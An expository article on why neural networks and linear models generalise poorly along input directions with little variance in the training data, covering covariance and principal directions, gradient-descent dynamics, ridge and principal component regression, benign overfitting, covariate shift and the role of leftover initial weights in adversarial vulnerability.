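# How deep networks generalise along input directions that vary little in the training data

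## Variance and coverage of training data

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, and a deep network computes its output through many successive layers. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs match the known answers, or labels, for a set of examples. The network generalises if its outputs are also right for inputs outside that set. Networks often generalise very well to new inputs that resemble the training examples, but they can fail badly when an input changes in a way that hardly varied among those examples.

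Suppose a network is trained to predict house prices from sales on a single street, where floor area varies but distance to the railway station barely does. The network may price another house on the street to within a few per cent and still be wrong by almost any amount about a similar house two kilometres further from the station. The sales contain almost no information about how distance affects price, so the prediction for the more distant house depends on the details of the network and its training. Statisticians encountered this problem in linear regression long before deep learning, and much of the vocabulary below comes from their work.

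### Principal directions

Any input to a network is a list of numbers. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, consists of greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so each image is a list of 784 brightness values. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, needs 3,072 numbers per image. Each list is a vector, or a point in a space with one axis for each number. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, recommend thinking of a dataset as a cloud of points in that space. Moving in a given direction through the space changes the numbers in fixed proportions, for example by brightening every pixel equally.

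The covariance matrix describes the shape of the cloud. Write x for an input, μ for the average input and E for an average over the training distribution. The matrix is then

Σ = E[(x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ].

The diagonal of the covariance matrix Σ holds the variance of each input number, and the entry in row i and column j measures how much numbers i and j rise and fall together. For any direction u of length 1, the variance of the data along u is uᵀΣu. An eigenvector of Σ is a direction v that the matrix only stretches, so that Σv = λv, and the eigenvalue λ is the variance of the data along v. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, describe the data's coordinates along these eigenvectors, or principal directions, as uncorrelated variables that successively maximise variance. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear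 Models*, sort the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and separate a few "major" directions from the many "minor" ones that follow.

Variance depends on units. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by a million. Rescaling one input also rotates the principal directions, as *Seven confluence principles* shows by doubling a variable. Whether a variance of 0.01 is large or small depends on how far the input will move, so a *low-variance direction* here means one along which the training data vary little compared with the change being tested. An *unseen direction* is one along which they do not vary at all, whatever units are used.

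A *perturbation* is a change δ added to an input. Since Σ is symmetric, one can always choose its eigenvectors v₁, …, v_d to be perpendicular, of length 1, and enough to span the space. Every perturbation then splits exactly into pieces along them:

δ = c₁v₁ + … + c_d v_d, with cᵢ = vᵢᵀδ.

Dividing cᵢ, the perturbation's component along vᵢ, by √λᵢ, the standard deviation of the data in that direction, shows how unusual that component is. For an input of length 10, a perturbation of length 0.1 is only 1% of the input's length, but along a direction with standard deviation 0.01 it moves the input by ten standard deviations. In a linear model, whose output is wᵀx for some list of slopes w, the *response* (the change in output) is the sum of the terms cᵢ(wᵀvᵢ), so one can study each direction separately. For a deep network, this holds approximately for small perturbations around a given input.

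### Constant inputs, nearly constant inputs and inputs that move together

Training data can lack variation in a direction because one input never changes, like the corner pixels of MNIST images, which are black throughout the training set. A constant input contributes a row and a column of zeros to Σ, and its effect on the output can't be distinguished from the rule's constant term. If c equals 5 in every example, the rules y = a + c and y = a + 5 fit equally well.

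If an input varies only slightly, say between 4.99 and 5.01, the data provide some evidence about its slope. But a slope of 1 changes the output by only 0.01 either way, so label errors of 0.1 will hide this effect unless there are very many examples.

A low-variance direction is easier to overlook when two inputs each vary widely but always together. Suppose a and b both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99. The data then has variance 1.99 along the principal direction (1, 1)/√2, where both inputs rise together, and only 0.01 along the other, (1, −1)/√2, where one rises as the other falls. Checking the dataset column by column will not reveal the low-variance direction, because the histograms of a and b each show ordinary variation.

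The pattern is common. Sea surface temperature and carbon dioxide, for example, have risen together over the historical record. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an image collection that may show camels only in deserts, so that it contains camels and meadows but no camels in meadows. In genetics, a polygenic risk score is a model, usually linear, that predicts a trait from many genetic variants. Many of these variants are near-duplicates of each other, and practitioners commonly keep one from each cluster. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) built 1,000 such scores for the pressure inside the eye from a mostly British training population, choosing different variants from the clusters each time. The choice made little difference to performance on held-out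 British participants but a much larger difference on a "non-British" group. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135.

### An example with two inputs

The simplest version of the problem has two inputs, a and b, that are equal in every training example. The true rule is y = 2a + b, and we fit a linear model y = pa + qb to noise-free examples. When a = b = t, the true output is 3t and the model's output is (p + q)t, so every pair of slopes with p + q = 3 fits the training data perfectly.

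| Slopes p, q | Training error | Response when a and b both rise by 1 | Response when b alone rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 (true rule) | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 3, 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1.5, 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| −7, 10 | 0 | 3 | 10 |

The principal directions of the training data, (1, 1) and (1, −1), separate the part of the slopes that the data determine from the part they leave open. Write the slopes as p = 1.5 + s and q = 1.5 − s. The data fix the 1.5, which governs the response when both inputs rise together, but leave s entirely open, because s matters only when a and b differ. The true rule has s = 0.5. Raising b alone by one unit is half a step along (1, 1) and half a step back along (1, −1). The first half-step changes the output by 1.5 in every model that fits the data, and the second changes it by −s, which can be anything. Gradient descent, the standard training method, reaches p =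 q = 1.5 if it starts from zero, but the true slopes, p = 2 and q = 1, fit the examples equally well.

D'Amour and colleagues compare this situation to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations. They also give an example in which the model has exactly the right form, a textbook epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so data from those early weeks determine only this difference. Two pairs of β and D that fitted the early data identically gave forecasts of peak infections that were orders of magnitude apart. Which forecast the fitting procedure produced depended on its arbitrarily chosen starting value of D.

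### Why held-out tests miss the problem

Researchers usually test a model by measuring its error on a random part of the data held out from training. In the example above, a = b in the held-out data too, so all the models in the table make identical predictions on it and receive identical scores. More test data from the same source would not distinguish them.

The problem is almost as bad when a and b differ slightly. Suppose the variance along (1, −1)/√2 is 0.0001, and a model's slope in that direction is wrong by 1. This adds 0.0001 to the mean squared error on the test set, which noise can easily hide. If an input moves one unit along the same direction, the squared error is 1, ten thousand times as much.

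Deep networks with nearly equal test accuracy can also behave differently on other kinds of input. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on the large photograph collection ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial parameters, among other things. Accuracy on the standard test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation across copies of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the standard images was little help in predicting its accuracy on the pixelated ones. The study did not measure how much ImageNet varies in the directions in which pixelation moves an image. Linking the differences between copies to low variance requires experiments that control the direction of the perturbation.

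### How variance is distributed in image data

Real image collections have many low-variance directions. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) computed the principal directions of two standard datasets and summed the variance along them, starting with the largest eigenvalue.

| Dataset | Input numbers per image | Directions holding 90% of variance | Directions holding 95% of variance |
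|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 86 | 153 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 98 | 216 |

In MNIST, the leading 86 directions hold nine tenths of the variance and the other 698 share the rest, so the average variance along one of the 698 is about one seventieth of the average along one of the 86. For CIFAR-10 the ratio is roughly 1 to 270. Variance is also uneven within the leading group. Ten directions hold about half the variance of MNIST, according to *Analyzing the Structure of Handwritten Digits* (2026). In ImageNet, a single direction that separates dark images from bright ones accounts for about 24% of the variance, according to *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets* (2022).

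The cause is mostly the same as in the example with a and b. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so the data vary widely along directions that brighten or darken whole regions and very little along directions that brighten one pixel and darken its neighbour.

Low-variance directions can contain information that is useful for classification. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, removed the first 512 principal directions from CIFAR-10. A standard network trained on the remaining 2% or so of the variance still classified about 85% of test images correctly. With only the first 16 directions, which hold about 72% of the variance, a network fitted more than 99% of the training images but classified only about 43% of the test images correctly. Even with only the last 1,024 directions, which hold 0.02% of the variance, a network reached 39% accuracy,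 compared with 10% for guessing. A network trained on such data thus gains accuracy by responding strongly to small changes in low-variance directions, and would lose much of that accuracy if those directions were deleted.

### Covariate shift and coverage

An input is *out-of-distribution* when it comes from a distribution other than the one that produced the training data. In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes but the rule linking input to output stays the same. For example, covariate shift occurs if a and b start to vary independently while y = 2a + b still holds. If the rule itself changes to y = a + 2b, this is no longer covariate shift, and no model fitted to the old data could be expected to predict y correctly.

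A classical remedy for covariate shift gives more weight to training examples that will be more common in use. *Progression* (2024) traces the idea to work by the statistician Shimodaira in 2000, in which each weight is the probability density in use divided by the density in training. These weights tend to infinity where the training density tends to zero, an obstacle that *Engression* (2023) describes for methods that attach error ranges to predictions. In the example with a = b, no training points lie off the line a = b, so there are none to weight more heavily.

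The important property of the training data is therefore *coverage*, the extent to which the inputs vary in all the directions, and over the ranges, in which people will use the model. Images have far too many dimensions to cover completely by brute force. Bandeira and colleagues note that 100 points are enough to sample an interval of length 1 at a spacing of 0.01, but a five-dimensional unit cube needs 10 billion at the same spacing.

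Training data can fail to cover an input because it lies outside the training range or because it lies along a direction in which the data do not vary. Suppose that a = b in training, with both running from −1 to 1. The input a = b = 5 is far outside the training range, but it lies along the direction seen in training, and every linear model that fits the data gives the correct answer, 15. Extrapolating beyond the range in this way requires an assumption about the shape of the rule, here that it is a straight line. At a = 0, b = 1, both inputs are within their training ranges, but the models disagree because the data do not determine the slope along the unseen direction.

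Xu and colleagues tested these two failures separately in ReLU networks, whose units output zero for a negative signal and pass a positive one through unchanged. The true rule was linear, and each input stayed within −10 to 10 in training but went as far as 50 in testing. The networks extrapolated well when the training data covered all directions around the origin. Errors were much larger when they fixed one input at 0.1 during training and kept the same test distributions. Restricting some inputs to positive values also often spoiled the extrapolation, although those inputs still had plenty of variance. Nonzero variance in every direction is enough to determine a linear model, but a ReLU network's slope can differ between regions, so it needs training examples on both sides of the origin.

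Generalising to new combinations of directions already in the data is easier than generalising to new directions. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) proves that, if perturbations add up in a hidden representation of the data, and under some further conditions, one can predict the effect of a new perturbation that is a linear combination of those in training. If the training perturbations lie along only two of three axes, the guarantee does not extend to the third. In *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, Dong and Ma (2022) study inputs whose individual distributions stay roughly the same while their joint distribution changes, as when a and b are equal in training but differ at test time. They prove that a model built as a sum of separate functions of the inputs can generalise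 despite this change, provided that the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is not tiny relative to the largest. Data with a = b violate this condition because the smallest eigenvalue is zero.

Training data can vary in every direction and still not cover every combination of inputs. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, study the reverse of the a = b problem, in which only one input is active at a time in training, as in trials of single drugs, and the model must predict the effects of combinations. Such data vary along a, along b and along their difference. But the product ab is zero in every example, so y = 2a + b and y = 2a + b + 5ab fit equally well, though they predict different outcomes when both drugs are given. Šola and colleagues recover the interaction by assuming a particular form for it, in which random variation enters inside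 the interaction term and always shifts the output in the same direction. Under this assumption, the spread of outcomes in single-drug trials provides information about untested combinations.

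## Linear theory of error in low-variance directions

Training produces a slope in every input direction, including directions in which the data contain no evidence about it. In linear regression, one can calculate this slope and its likely error. The error has two causes. Gradient descent changes the slope slowly along a low-variance direction, so the slope may still be near its starting value when training stops. If training continues until the slope fits the data, noise in the labels can move it far from the true value, because when the input varies little, fitting even a small amount of noise can require a large change in slope.

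### Learning speed along each direction

Suppose the labels follow y = xᵀw* plus noise, where w* lists the true slopes and the inputs have mean zero. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the current slopes w in the direction that lowers the average squared error fastest. With plenty of data, and taking half the average squared error as the loss, a step of size η changes w to w − ηΣ(w − w*). Since Σvᵢ = λᵢvᵢ, the slope error along each principal direction evolves independently of the others:

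eᵢ(t) = (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗ eᵢ(0), where eᵢ = vᵢᵀ(w − w*).

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) derives this formula and concludes that the number of steps needed grows with the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.

The earlier pair of inputs, with correlation 0.99, has eigenvalues of 1.99 and 0.01. With η = 0.5, the first step removes 99.5% of the slope error along (1, 1). Each step removes only 0.5% of the remaining error along (1, −1), so that error takes about 138 steps to halve. A much larger step size would not help, because above 2/1.99 the error along (1, 1) grows at every step.

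For uncorrelated inputs and in the limit of very small steps, *Position* (2025) gives the fraction learned of a slope that starts at zero as 1 − exp(−λᵢt), where λᵢ is the input variance and t is the number of steps times the step size. When a slope with input variance 1 has reached 99% of its true value, one with input variance 0.01 has reached only 4.5%. This shortfall has little effect on the training error.

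If λᵢ is zero, the multiplying factor is exactly 1 and the slope never changes. *Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron* (2026) gives an exact solution for training on one random example at a time and notes that the same holds there. For correlated Gaussian inputs, the solution applies after a rotation to the principal directions, so it covers unseen directions as well as constant inputs.

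Adding a second layer makes the order of learning depend on the labels too. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*, studied two-layer linear networks, which can represent only linear rules, on data with one high-variance direction and equal, smaller variance in all the others. Starting from tiny weights, such a network first learns along Σw*, the direction in which the inputs correlate with the output. In one simulation, the high-variance direction had 21 times the variance of each of the others. Although 91% of the squared length of w* lay outside that direction, Σw* pointed within 9 degrees of it. The network therefore began by fitting almost entirely along the high-variance direction and turned towards w* only later, at a speed limited by the variance in the remaining direction. *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise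 Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) also finds that learning speed in these networks depends on both the input variance and the strength of the input-output correlation.

### The solution of the a = b example

The formula gives the slopes p and q that gradient descent finds when a = b in every training example and the true rule is y = 2a + b. Every gradient points along (1, 1), so each step changes p and q by the same amount and p − q keeps its starting value. Training stops changing the slopes once p + q = 3.

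| Starting slopes p, q | p − q throughout training | Final slopes p, q | Response when b alone rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.4, −0.2 | 0.6 | 1.8, 1.2 | 1.2 |
| True rule | 1 | 2, 1 | 1 |

Starting from (0.4, −0.2) ends nearer the truth than starting from zero only because that starting point was already nearer in the direction that training cannot change. Starting from (−0.2, 0.4) would end at (1.2, 1.8), which is further from the truth than the result of starting from zero. *Lazy vs hasty* (2022) states the general rule that the final slopes are the smallest ones that fit the data plus the part of the starting slopes that lay in unseen directions. Deep networks start from random weights, and in ReLU networks some of that randomness survives training in a similar way.

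### How small variance amplifies label noise

Now suppose that there are many more examples than inputs and that training runs to completion. The result is the least-squares fit, the slopes with the lowest squared error on the n training examples. If the label noise has variance σ², the fitted slope along vᵢ differs from the true one by a random error of variance about σ²/(nλᵢ). At test time this error multiplies the input's displacement along vᵢ. Write τᵢ for the test variance along vᵢ, or more exactly the mean squared displacement from the training average. The excess risk, meaning the expected squared error beyond that of the true rule, is then about

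(σ²/n) Σᵢ τᵢ/λᵢ.

When the test inputs come from the training distribution, τᵢ equals λᵢ and every direction adds σ²/n to the error, however small its variance. The slope error is large in a low-variance direction, but the test inputs vary so little along it that the two effects cancel. They no longer cancel when the test variance rises above the training variance. The table gives the contribution of a single direction for σ² = 1 and n = 1,000.

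| Training variance λ | Typical slope error | Added risk in distribution | Added risk when test variance is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 0.0001 | 3.2 | 0.001 | 10 |

In the bottom row, the direction contributes a negligible 0.001 to the error on a held-out test but 10 after the shift. Reducing the 10 to 0.001 with more data of the same kind would take 10 million examples. An example with more variation along the direction would reduce the error far more than another ordinary one.

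Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved a general version of the formula for models that include the true rule. Their version replaces the two variances with Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data determine a model's parameters. They also proved a matching lower bound, which shows that no method using only the training data can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor across a whole neighbourhood of true rules. Reweighting the training examples does not help in this setting.

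One example uses logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no labels, with test inputs moved a distance r along a direction that has no effect on the true labels. The model can still fail on these inputs because its fitted slope along that direction is not exactly zero, which makes the bound on the excess risk grow with r².

The optimality result assumes that the model can represent the true rule. If the true rule is curved and the model is a straight line, the line that fits the training inputs best may not be the best one for the test inputs, even with unlimited data. Ge and colleagues show that reweighting can then be necessary, but their guarantee requires the ratio of test density to training density to be bounded. Neither result covers an unseen direction, where λᵢ = 0 and the noise formula is infinite.

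### What a penalty on large slopes can do

Ridge regression limits noise amplification by minimising the sum of squared errors plus a penalty γ‖w‖². Along vᵢ it multiplies the noise-free least-squares slope by nλᵢ/(nλᵢ + γ), which is close to 1 for large eigenvalues and close to 0 for small ones. Random noise added to the inputs acts in much the same way. *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile* (2026) explains that without a penalty, the risk contains inverse powers of the sample eigenvalues, which can become huge, and that a fixed penalty keeps those terms bounded.

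But a penalty does not supply the missing information. In the bottom row of the table, if the true slope is 1, the best choice, γ = 1, reduces the added risk from 10 to 0.91. Simply setting the slope to zero would reduce it to 1. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from replacing a very noisy estimate with one close to zero, which is a good estimate only if the true slope is small.

### Benign overfitting

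Deep networks often have more parameters than training examples and can fit every label exactly, including the noise. In the linear counterpart, there are more input variables than examples, so infinitely many sets of slopes fit perfectly. Gradient descent from zero converges to the *minimum-norm* solution, the one whose slopes have the smallest sum of squares. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when this solution predicts well despite fitting the noise.

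Their answer depends on the number of low-variance directions and on how evenly the variance is spread among them. After setting aside the k directions of largest variance, they define two effective ranks for the rest:

r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)/λ_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)²/Σ_{i>k} λᵢ².

Both r_k and R_k equal the number of remaining directions if these all have the same variance, and both are smaller if a few directions have most of the variance. Let k be the smallest number for which r_k exceeds a certain constant times n. Up to constant factors, label noise with variance σ² then adds σ²(k/n + n/R_k) to the excess risk. The k/n term is the usual error from estimating k slopes. The n/R_k term is the error from fitting the noise exactly, and it is small only if there are many more low-variance directions than examples.

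With that many directions available, the minimum-norm solution can fit the noise in each label using a tiny slope along each direction. A new input varies along the same directions but in a different random combination, so the tiny contributions mostly cancel. When there are only as many equally varying directions as training examples, the noise can't be spread as thinly, and Bartlett and colleagues show that the excess risk stays above a constant multiple of the noise variance. The total variance must also be small compared with n, or the fit will distort the true slopes.

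Tang and colleagues used a suitable covariance in simulations, with ten directions of variance 1 and n² directions of variance n^(−1.5). For n = 10,000 and σ² = 1, this means 100 million directions of variance one millionth, and the formula gives a noise contribution of about 0.001. However, the slopes fitted to the noise still have a combined length of about 10. A perturbation of length 1 in the direction of those slopes therefore changes the output by about 10, while a random perturbation of the same length among the low-variance directions typically changes it by 0.001. Both perturbations are only a tenth as long as the part of an ordinary input that lies in the low-variance directions.

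An adversary who knows the model can find the harmful direction. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proves that, under benign overfitting, the ordinary risk can fall to zero as data accumulate while the risk under adversarial perturbations grows without limit. This happens even if the true rule is insensitive to such perturbations, and no ridge penalty makes both risks small.

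### Beneficial and malignant shifts

Covariate shifts need not raise the error. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, considered a shift that multiplies the variance in the k leading directions by α and the variance in all the others by β. They assumed that the training and test covariance matrices share their eigenvectors. Up to constants, the noise contribution becomes

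σ²(α k/n + β n/R_k).

Mallinar and colleagues call a shift *beneficial* if it lowers the excess risk and *malignant* if it raises it. The same shift can be either, depending on the number of low-variance directions. Suppose α = 2, β = 0.1, k = 10 and n = 1,000. With 2,000 low-variance directions, n/R_k is 0.5, and the shift reduces the bracket from 0.51 to 0.07. With 10 million, n/R_k is 0.0001, and the shift raises the bracket from 0.010 to 0.020. In simulations with the same α and β, they saw the shift change from beneficial to malignant as the number of inputs grew.

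They also found both kinds of shift on real images, using minimum-norm linear models trained on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Blurring the test images reduced their variance and made the models more accurate than they were on the original test images. Adding pixel noise raised the variance in the low-variance directions and reduced accuracy. The image labels do not follow a linear rule, and the corrupted images do not share the training images' principal directions, so the pattern held outside the theorem's assumptions.

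Changing the training data can have the same effect. *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) considers using data from related tasks to help fit a target task. If those data have α times the variance of the target data in every direction, the part of the error due to bias stays the same and the inflation due to noise falls by a factor of α.

### Ridge regression and principal component regression under covariate shift

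Tang and colleagues allowed the test inputs to have any covariance matrix, not just one that shares its eigenvectors with the training covariance. Their training data have k major directions and many minor ones. Ridge regression, including the limit of no penalty, keeps its in-distribution error rate if the shift satisfies two conditions. In the major directions, the test variance must not exceed a fixed multiple of the training variance. In the minor directions, the overall size of the test covariance must be similar to or smaller than that of the training covariance.

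How the test variance is distributed among the minor directions makes no difference. The training examples span only n of a much larger number of dimensions, so the minor part of a test input is almost perpendicular to them whichever way it points. The simulations were consistent with this result. Multiplying the measures of shift in the major or the minor directions by up to 100 raised the excess risk, but it still fell roughly as 1/n as data were added.

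The excess risk falls more slowly as n grows when the test inputs vary strongly in the minor directions. Tang and colleagues prove this for a case with k directions of variance 1 and about √n directions of variance about 1/√n. If the test inputs do not vary in the minor directions, ridge regression with penalty γ = √n has an excess risk of order 1/n. If they instead have variance 1 in every direction, noise in each minor slope adds an error of about σ²√n/(√n + γ)², so the roughly √n minor slopes together add about σ²n/(√n + γ)². A larger γ reduces this error but also shrinks the major slopes by a fraction of about γ/n, which adds an error of order (γ/n)².

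| Penalty γ | Risk from noise in minor slopes | Risk from shrinking major slopes |
|---|---|---|
| √n | constant | 1/n |
| n^0.75 | 1/√n | 1/√n |
| n | 1/n | constant |

More data does not reduce the error when γ = √n, the penalty that worked in distribution. The best compromise is γ = n^0.75, and the paper proves that no penalty achieves a better rate than 1/√n.

*Principal component regression* avoids the compromise by treating the two groups of directions separately. Tang and colleagues use half of the data, without the labels, to estimate the k major directions. They use the other half to fit an ordinary least-squares model in those directions, and set the slope in every perpendicular direction to zero. The excess risk comes from noise in the k fitted slopes and error in locating the major directions, both of order 1/n in this case. The location error stays small if the major and minor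 eigenvalues are clearly separated. The method does not need a large number of minor directions.

An experiment tested the comparison with ten major directions, noise of variance 0.1 and test variance 1 in every direction. Excess risk was averaged over ten runs at each sample size n. On a log-log plot of excess risk against n, the slope was −0.99 for principal component regression and −0.48 for ridge regression with its best penalty. A hundredfold increase in data therefore divides excess risk by about 95 for principal component regression and by about 9 for ridge regression.

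This advantage requires the true slopes in the minor directions to be zero or nearly zero. They are exactly zero in both the simulations and the theorem behind the 1/n rate, so principal component regression gets them right by assuming they are zero rather than learning them from data. The lower bound of Ge and colleagues still holds because it applies to methods that must also work for nonzero slopes.

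The a = b example violates the condition. If a and b differ slightly in training, principal component regression keeps only the direction (1, 1) and gives both inputs a slope of 1.5, however many examples it is trained on. CIFAR-10 may also violate the condition, since the regression would discard the low-variance directions that Prach and Lampert found useful for classification along with the noise.

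The error of minimum-norm regression also depends heavily on which input directions affect the true output, even without label noise. Watanabe and colleagues derived an exact formula for this error when the data have a single high-variance direction. With three times as many input dimensions as examples and 21 times as much variance in that direction as in each of the others, the formula gives an in-distribution error of about 1% of the output's variance if the true rule depends only on the high-variance direction. The error is 67% if the rule depends only on the other directions.

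### Kernels, random features and learned features

The same analysis extends to curved functions if the model is linear in a fixed set of features, which are functions of the input chosen before training. Kernel regression uses such a set, often an infinite one, and each feature's eigenvalue η takes the place of the variance λ. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, calculated that a fit to n examples recovers on average a fraction nη/(nη + κ) of each feature's true coefficient, where κ depends on the penalty and on the other eigenvalues. As in ridge regression, the fitted coefficients of features with small eigenvalues stay close to zero until n is large. The derivation uses the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics.

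Very wide neural networks can behave like kernel regression, because each weight moves so little in training that the features hardly change. Canatar and colleagues tested their formula on 1,000 MNIST images of eights and nines, changing how often each test image appeared to raise or lower the predicted error. The error of a ReLU network with 2,000 units in each hidden layer closely matched the predictions in both cases.

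Three papers from 2025 extend the theory, but it still depends on coverage. *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* gives exact formulas for the error of random-feature models under covariate shift. These models keep their first layer at its random starting values and train only the output layer. *Spectral Algorithms under Covariate Shift* analyses reweighted versions of a broad family of kernel methods, and *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* allows the true rule to lie outside the set of functions that the kernel can represent. Both restrict how large the ratio of test density to training density can be, which rules out test inputs displaced along an unseen direction.

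An ordinary deep network learns its features, so linear theory cannot predict the result from the covariance of the inputs alone. A hidden layer can stretch a low-variance direction that helps predict the labels, or shrink a high-variance direction that does not. The eigenvalues that govern later learning then differ from those of the raw data. The formulas above also assume that the network has the same slope everywhere, but the slope of a ReLU network can vary between inputs.

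Mallinar and colleagues found a limit to the linear theory when they trained three-layer ReLU networks to fit artificial data almost perfectly. When the inputs had more dimensions than there were training examples, the networks responded to beneficial and malignant shifts much as minimum-norm linear models do. When there were more examples than dimensions, both kinds of shift raised the error, although malignant shifts raised it more. The width of the hidden layers did not change either result, so having many parameters was not enough to make the linear theory apply. Image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, behaved like the networks with more examples than dimensions.

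## Theory of what networks do in directions without data

In the linear a = b example, gradient descent left the difference between the two slopes at its starting value. The first layer of a neural network keeps its starting weights along an unseen direction for the same reason. These weights are random, so the trained network responds to a perturbation in that direction even though it did not learn this response from the training data. Nonlinear units also allow many more rules to fit the data, so the response depends on which one training reaches.

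### Leftover initial weights

Melamed and colleagues analysed a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units,

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ max(wᵢᵀx, 0).

The input x has d coordinates, wᵢ holds the first-layer weights of unit i, and uᵢ is the unit's output weight. The sign of N(x) is the predicted class. Each entry of wᵢ starts at a random value with variance 1/d, a standard choice. Each uᵢ is fixed at either 1/√m or −1/√m, so training changes only the first layer. The training inputs lie in a flat subspace through the origin with d − ℓ dimensions, which leaves ℓ unseen directions perpendicular to it.

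For a single training example x, the gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ is a multiple of x. The gradient therefore lies in the data subspace, so training leaves ŵᵢ, the part of wᵢ perpendicular to that subspace, at its initial value.

The leftover weights have no effect on inputs in the subspace, because ŵᵢᵀx is zero there. Held-out data from the same source therefore cannot reveal them. At a point x₀ in the subspace, the slope of the output in the unseen directions is the sum of uᵢŵᵢ over the k units that are active, meaning that their signal wᵢᵀx₀ is positive. Each term is a random vector with ℓ entries of variance 1/(md), so the sum has a squared length of about kℓ/(md). Melamed and colleagues prove that its length is at least

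√(kℓ/2md)

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16).

If inputs the size of an MNIST image (d = 784) vary in only 32 directions, then ℓ = 752. With half of the units active, the bound is √(0.5 × 752/(2 × 784)), or about 0.49, and the typical slope is 0.69. Only the fraction of active units matters, so widening the network does not reduce the slope. Adding more examples from the same subspace does not reduce it either.

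An input whose entries are all around 1 has length √784 = 28. If the network outputs 3 for this input and the slope stays at 0.69, a perturbation of length 4.3 (about 15% of the input's length) along the steepest unseen direction brings the output to zero. A random perturbation of the same length within the 752 unseen directions would typically change the output by about 0.1, so adding random noise is a weak test for this failure.

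The slope may change as the input moves, because units turn on and off. Melamed and colleagues therefore prove separately that some perturbation changes the predicted class. They construct it by adding the leftover weights of all units with negative output weights and subtracting those of all units with positive ones. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so moving along this sum raises the signal into every negative unit and lowers the signal into every positive unit, which reduces the output. Moving the opposite way increases it. The construction uses only the leftover weights, so the same direction works for every input in the subspace, although its sign depends on the class and the length of the perturbation depends on the output.

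This second theorem is much more restrictive than the first because it requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)log(m²d), which allows at most three hidden units in the MNIST-sized example. If one of the three is active and has the opposing sign, the theorem bounds the perturbation's length by about 35 times the output. For any output above 0.8, this bound exceeds the input's length. The theorem is more informative in very high dimensions because, if the fractions of unseen directions and of active opposing units stay constant as d grows, the bound remains a fixed multiple of the output while the input's length grows as √d. Melamed and colleagues describe the limit on width as a technical limitation of their proof.

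Their experiments suggest that the effect does not depend on such narrow networks. They trained three-layer networks on random points from a 28-dimensional sphere placed in 784 dimensions, and on MNIST images projected onto 32 principal directions. For 200 points from each dataset, they used a standard gradient-based attack to search for a perturbation that changed the predicted label. When they reduced the initial weights of the first layer, perturbations perpendicular to the data subspace had to be larger to change the label, but the size needed within the subspace barely changed, as one would expect if leftover weights cause the vulnerability.

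The projection removed all variance along the unseen directions. In the original MNIST images, many of those directions have a little variance, so training changes the weights along them at a speed that depends on the eigenvalue. Real data may also lie near a curved surface instead of a flat subspace. The data can then vary around one image along a direction that is perpendicular to the surface at another image, so training can change the weights along that direction. Melamed and colleagues leave the curved case as an open problem.

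### Smaller initial weights and weight decay

If the leftover weights cause the response, shrinking them should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues prove that when the initial weights have standard deviation β, the slope in the unseen directions is, with high probability, at most β√(2kℓ/m). The standard choice is β = 1/√d. Reducing it to 1/(d√2), which is about 40 times smaller when d = 784, limits the slope to 1/√d, or 0.036. Changing the sign of an output of order 1 then takes a perturbation about as long as the input.

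Weight decay achieves the same thing during training. It adds a penalty ½λ‖w‖² to the loss, and along an unseen direction this penalty is the only term with a gradient. Each step of size η multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ, so after T steps they have shrunk by a factor of

(1 − ηλ)^T.

With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, 61% of the leftover slope remains after 10,000 steps and 0.7% after 100,000. Matching the effect of the small initial weights above takes about 74,000 steps, and a network may fit its training data long before then.

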